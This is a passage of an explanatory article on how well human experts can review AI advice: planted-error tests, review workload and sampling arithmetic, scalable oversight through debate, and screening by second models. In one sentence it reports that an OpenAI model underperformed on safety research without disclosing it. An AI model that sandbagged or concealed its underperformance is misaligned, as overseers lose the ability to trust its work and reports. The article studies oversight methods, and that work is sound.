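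Review can work very well when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note can usually remember what was in it, but someone reviewing a model's advice has no original to compare it with.

Careful review also uses up the time that AI was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafted messages can leave physicians with more editing. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, warned that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". Dartmouth reports that adapting the drafts to each physician's writing style improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

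### How many planted errors experts find

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so a fair test must also count objections to good answers. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports such a test, using teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points, and after screening counted 26 as valid planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

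The expert reviewers objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so they often missed even large errors.

The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping one's own score is often the right response to a planted error, and only 17% of the revisions made after a planted error moved towards the false score. But the same reluctance to revise may have stopped the experts from accepting useful corrections, much as the physicians in NOHARM left out good recommendations.

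The 44% does not estimate how many bad medical answers a doctor would catch, because a wrong score for a video's visual design is very different from a wrong drug dose. The experts' task was easier than medical review in some ways. They had formed their own opinions before seeing the AI's, and the researchers had excluded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, whereas a doctor who checks a dose usually needs outside knowledge. The task was harder in another way, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste and the experts often disagreed before they saw the AI's scores. The safest lesson is that developers of AI advice should test their own reviewers by planting errors in the answers they review, and count the false alarms too.

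### How many answers experts would have to read

A better model does not necessarily mean fewer harmful answers get past reviewers. The number that do is

harmful approvals = answers reviewed × share that are harmful × share of harmful answers that reviewers miss

Suppose a clinic's reviewers read 10,000 AI answers a month, 2% are harmful, and the reviewers miss half of those. They approve 100 harmful answers a month. If the volume triples and a new model halves the share that is harmful, they approve 30,000 × 1% × 50% = 150, assuming they are as careful as before. But with the same staff, they would have a third as much time for each answer. If they then missed 70% of the harmful answers, they would approve 210.

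Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes this argument about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit AI-written text. When patent examiners have less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are weaker. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling their number postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito's model uses assumed growth rates, and he accepts that it may not apply to a hospital, whose staff control how many cases they take on.

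Expert review is hard to scale to public chatbots. OpenAI counted more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health in July. If experts reviewed one answer per person at 127 seconds each, they would need about 10.6 million hours a week, or about 265,000 full-time reviewers. This is a rough estimate, because 127 seconds is the median time that Feng and colleagues' physicians took to compare two answers, not to review one.

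Developers can review a random sample instead, but very rare errors require a very large one. If severe errors occur in 1 in 10,000 answers, the chance that a sample of *n* answers contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

If a model makes severe errors in 1 of every 10,000 answers, the chance of finding none in a sample of 30,000 is about 5%. A developer who reviews 30,000 answers and finds no severe errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 127 seconds per answer, the review would take one physician about 1,060 hours, or six months of full-time work. If the physician finds one severe error, the developer needs a total sample of about 47,000 answers with no others to support the same claim. The result applies only to that version of the model and that mix of questions.

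The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they caught only 44%, as in *EduPanel*, the developer would need about 68,000 answers and 2,400 hours.

Disagreement between experts makes "none found" even harder to interpret. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. That figure covers all kinds of criteria, but they would probably disagree about some severe errors too. Suppose three reviewers read each answer, and each independently recognises a severe error 80% of the time. They will record 51% of the severe errors if all three must flag an error for it to count, and 99% if one flag is enough.

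The second rule also counts every false alarm. If the reviewers together wrongly flag 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 will produce about three false alarms, and even a perfect chatbot will have a 5% chance of a clean result. So "none found" usually means that none remained after someone had settled the disputes. A developer should report how many answers at least one reviewer flagged and how it decided which flags to dismiss. These details matter most on contested questions, such as whether an answer about 7-OH needs an overdose warning.

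Google's AMIE is an AI system that interviews patients before appointments. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues' *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), physicians watched all 100 conversations live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. With 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The absence of safety stops does not mean that the advice contained no mistakes, because the supervisors could correct smaller errors with the patient afterwards.

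### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Even unlimited time would not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error. In one of Dong and colleagues' videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge spotted the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it.

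As models improve, more reviewers will be in this position, like Goldman's novice listening to an expert. Researchers call the problem of supervising a more capable system "scalable oversight". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Review also assumes that a model is trying to do good work, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

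In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each adviser is meant to expose the other's mistakes, including those the judge could not have found alone. The usual alternative in these experiments is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens ordinary review of a chatbot's answer to consultancy.

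*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on claims about COVID-19 with 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, using Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar scientific topics.

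| Share of correct judgements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped and a single adviser did not. Rahman and colleagues' results show why a single adviser is risky. When a judge was right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge stayed right only 49.3% of the time. But when the judge was wrong and the adviser was right, the judge switched to the correct answer 74.7% of the time.

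The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time because the researchers had assigned it a side at random. Real chatbots are right far more often on most factual questions, so ordinary advice does less damage than the experiments suggest. The gains from debate are also modest. Carro and colleagues' judges started below 50% accuracy because about half of them held a false belief about the topic, and they finished only slightly above 50%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

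All the judges in both studies were lay people, and the claims had known answers. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Doctors judging a medical debate might gain more than lay people because they can follow technical arguments, or less because they already know the main ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

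In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on publicly disputed questions, sceptical judges became more accurate after hearing a debate between both sides, rising from 62.0% to 69.0%, despite the risk that giving the false side an equal chance to speak would create false balance. Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is less promising. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but it brought no clear gain for the other commercial models and made one small open model much less accurate. On a question of value such as assisted dying, debate could help a reviewer understand the strongest arguments on each side, but no accuracy score could show that the reviewer had chosen correctly.

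### Sending experts the right answers

Experts' time goes further if software chooses which answers they read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes screening mathematical proofs this way. A model first divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and proposes possible errors in each. It then judges separately whether each error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. Judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. The software rejects a proof if any objection holds up.

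The researchers set the screen to reject very few valid proofs. At that setting, the screen left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs to read, on average, than asking a model for repeated verdicts on the whole proof, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the model to judge objections.

A screen for proofs of hard problems mainly has to avoid discarding the rare valid one, whereas a screen for advice, most of which is acceptable, mainly has to avoid letting a harmful answer skip review. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a screen flags 95 of them along with 10% of the others. Experts would have to read 1,085 answers, which would take about 38 hours instead of the 353 needed to read all 10,000. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 11 harmful answers. But if the experts recognised only half of the harmful answers they read, more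 than 50 of the 100 would still get through. Nie and colleagues did not test their method on medical or legal advice.

The screen also needs a clear definition of an error. It could flag an answer about 7-OH for omitting the risk of mixing it with other drugs, but it couldn't determine whether the answer overstates the overdose risk, because the evidence on that risk is still inconclusive.

A second model can do the screening. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts. When the model that wrote the pieces reviewed them twice, each time in a fresh session, it found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different company's model raised this to 56.7%. The improvement may have come more from the second model's ability than from the use of two different models, since two reviews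 by a strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A weaker outside model gave no advantage. Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in medicine. On NOHARM, having a model review another model's answer worked better than having it review its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average, but the strength of the final reviewer mattered more.

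Two models that agree can both be wrong. Song cites an analysis of multiple-choice tests which found that when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Experts who read only the answers on which models disagree will never see these shared mistakes. They should also read a random sample of the answers that every model approved, so the developer can estimate how many harmful answers get through.
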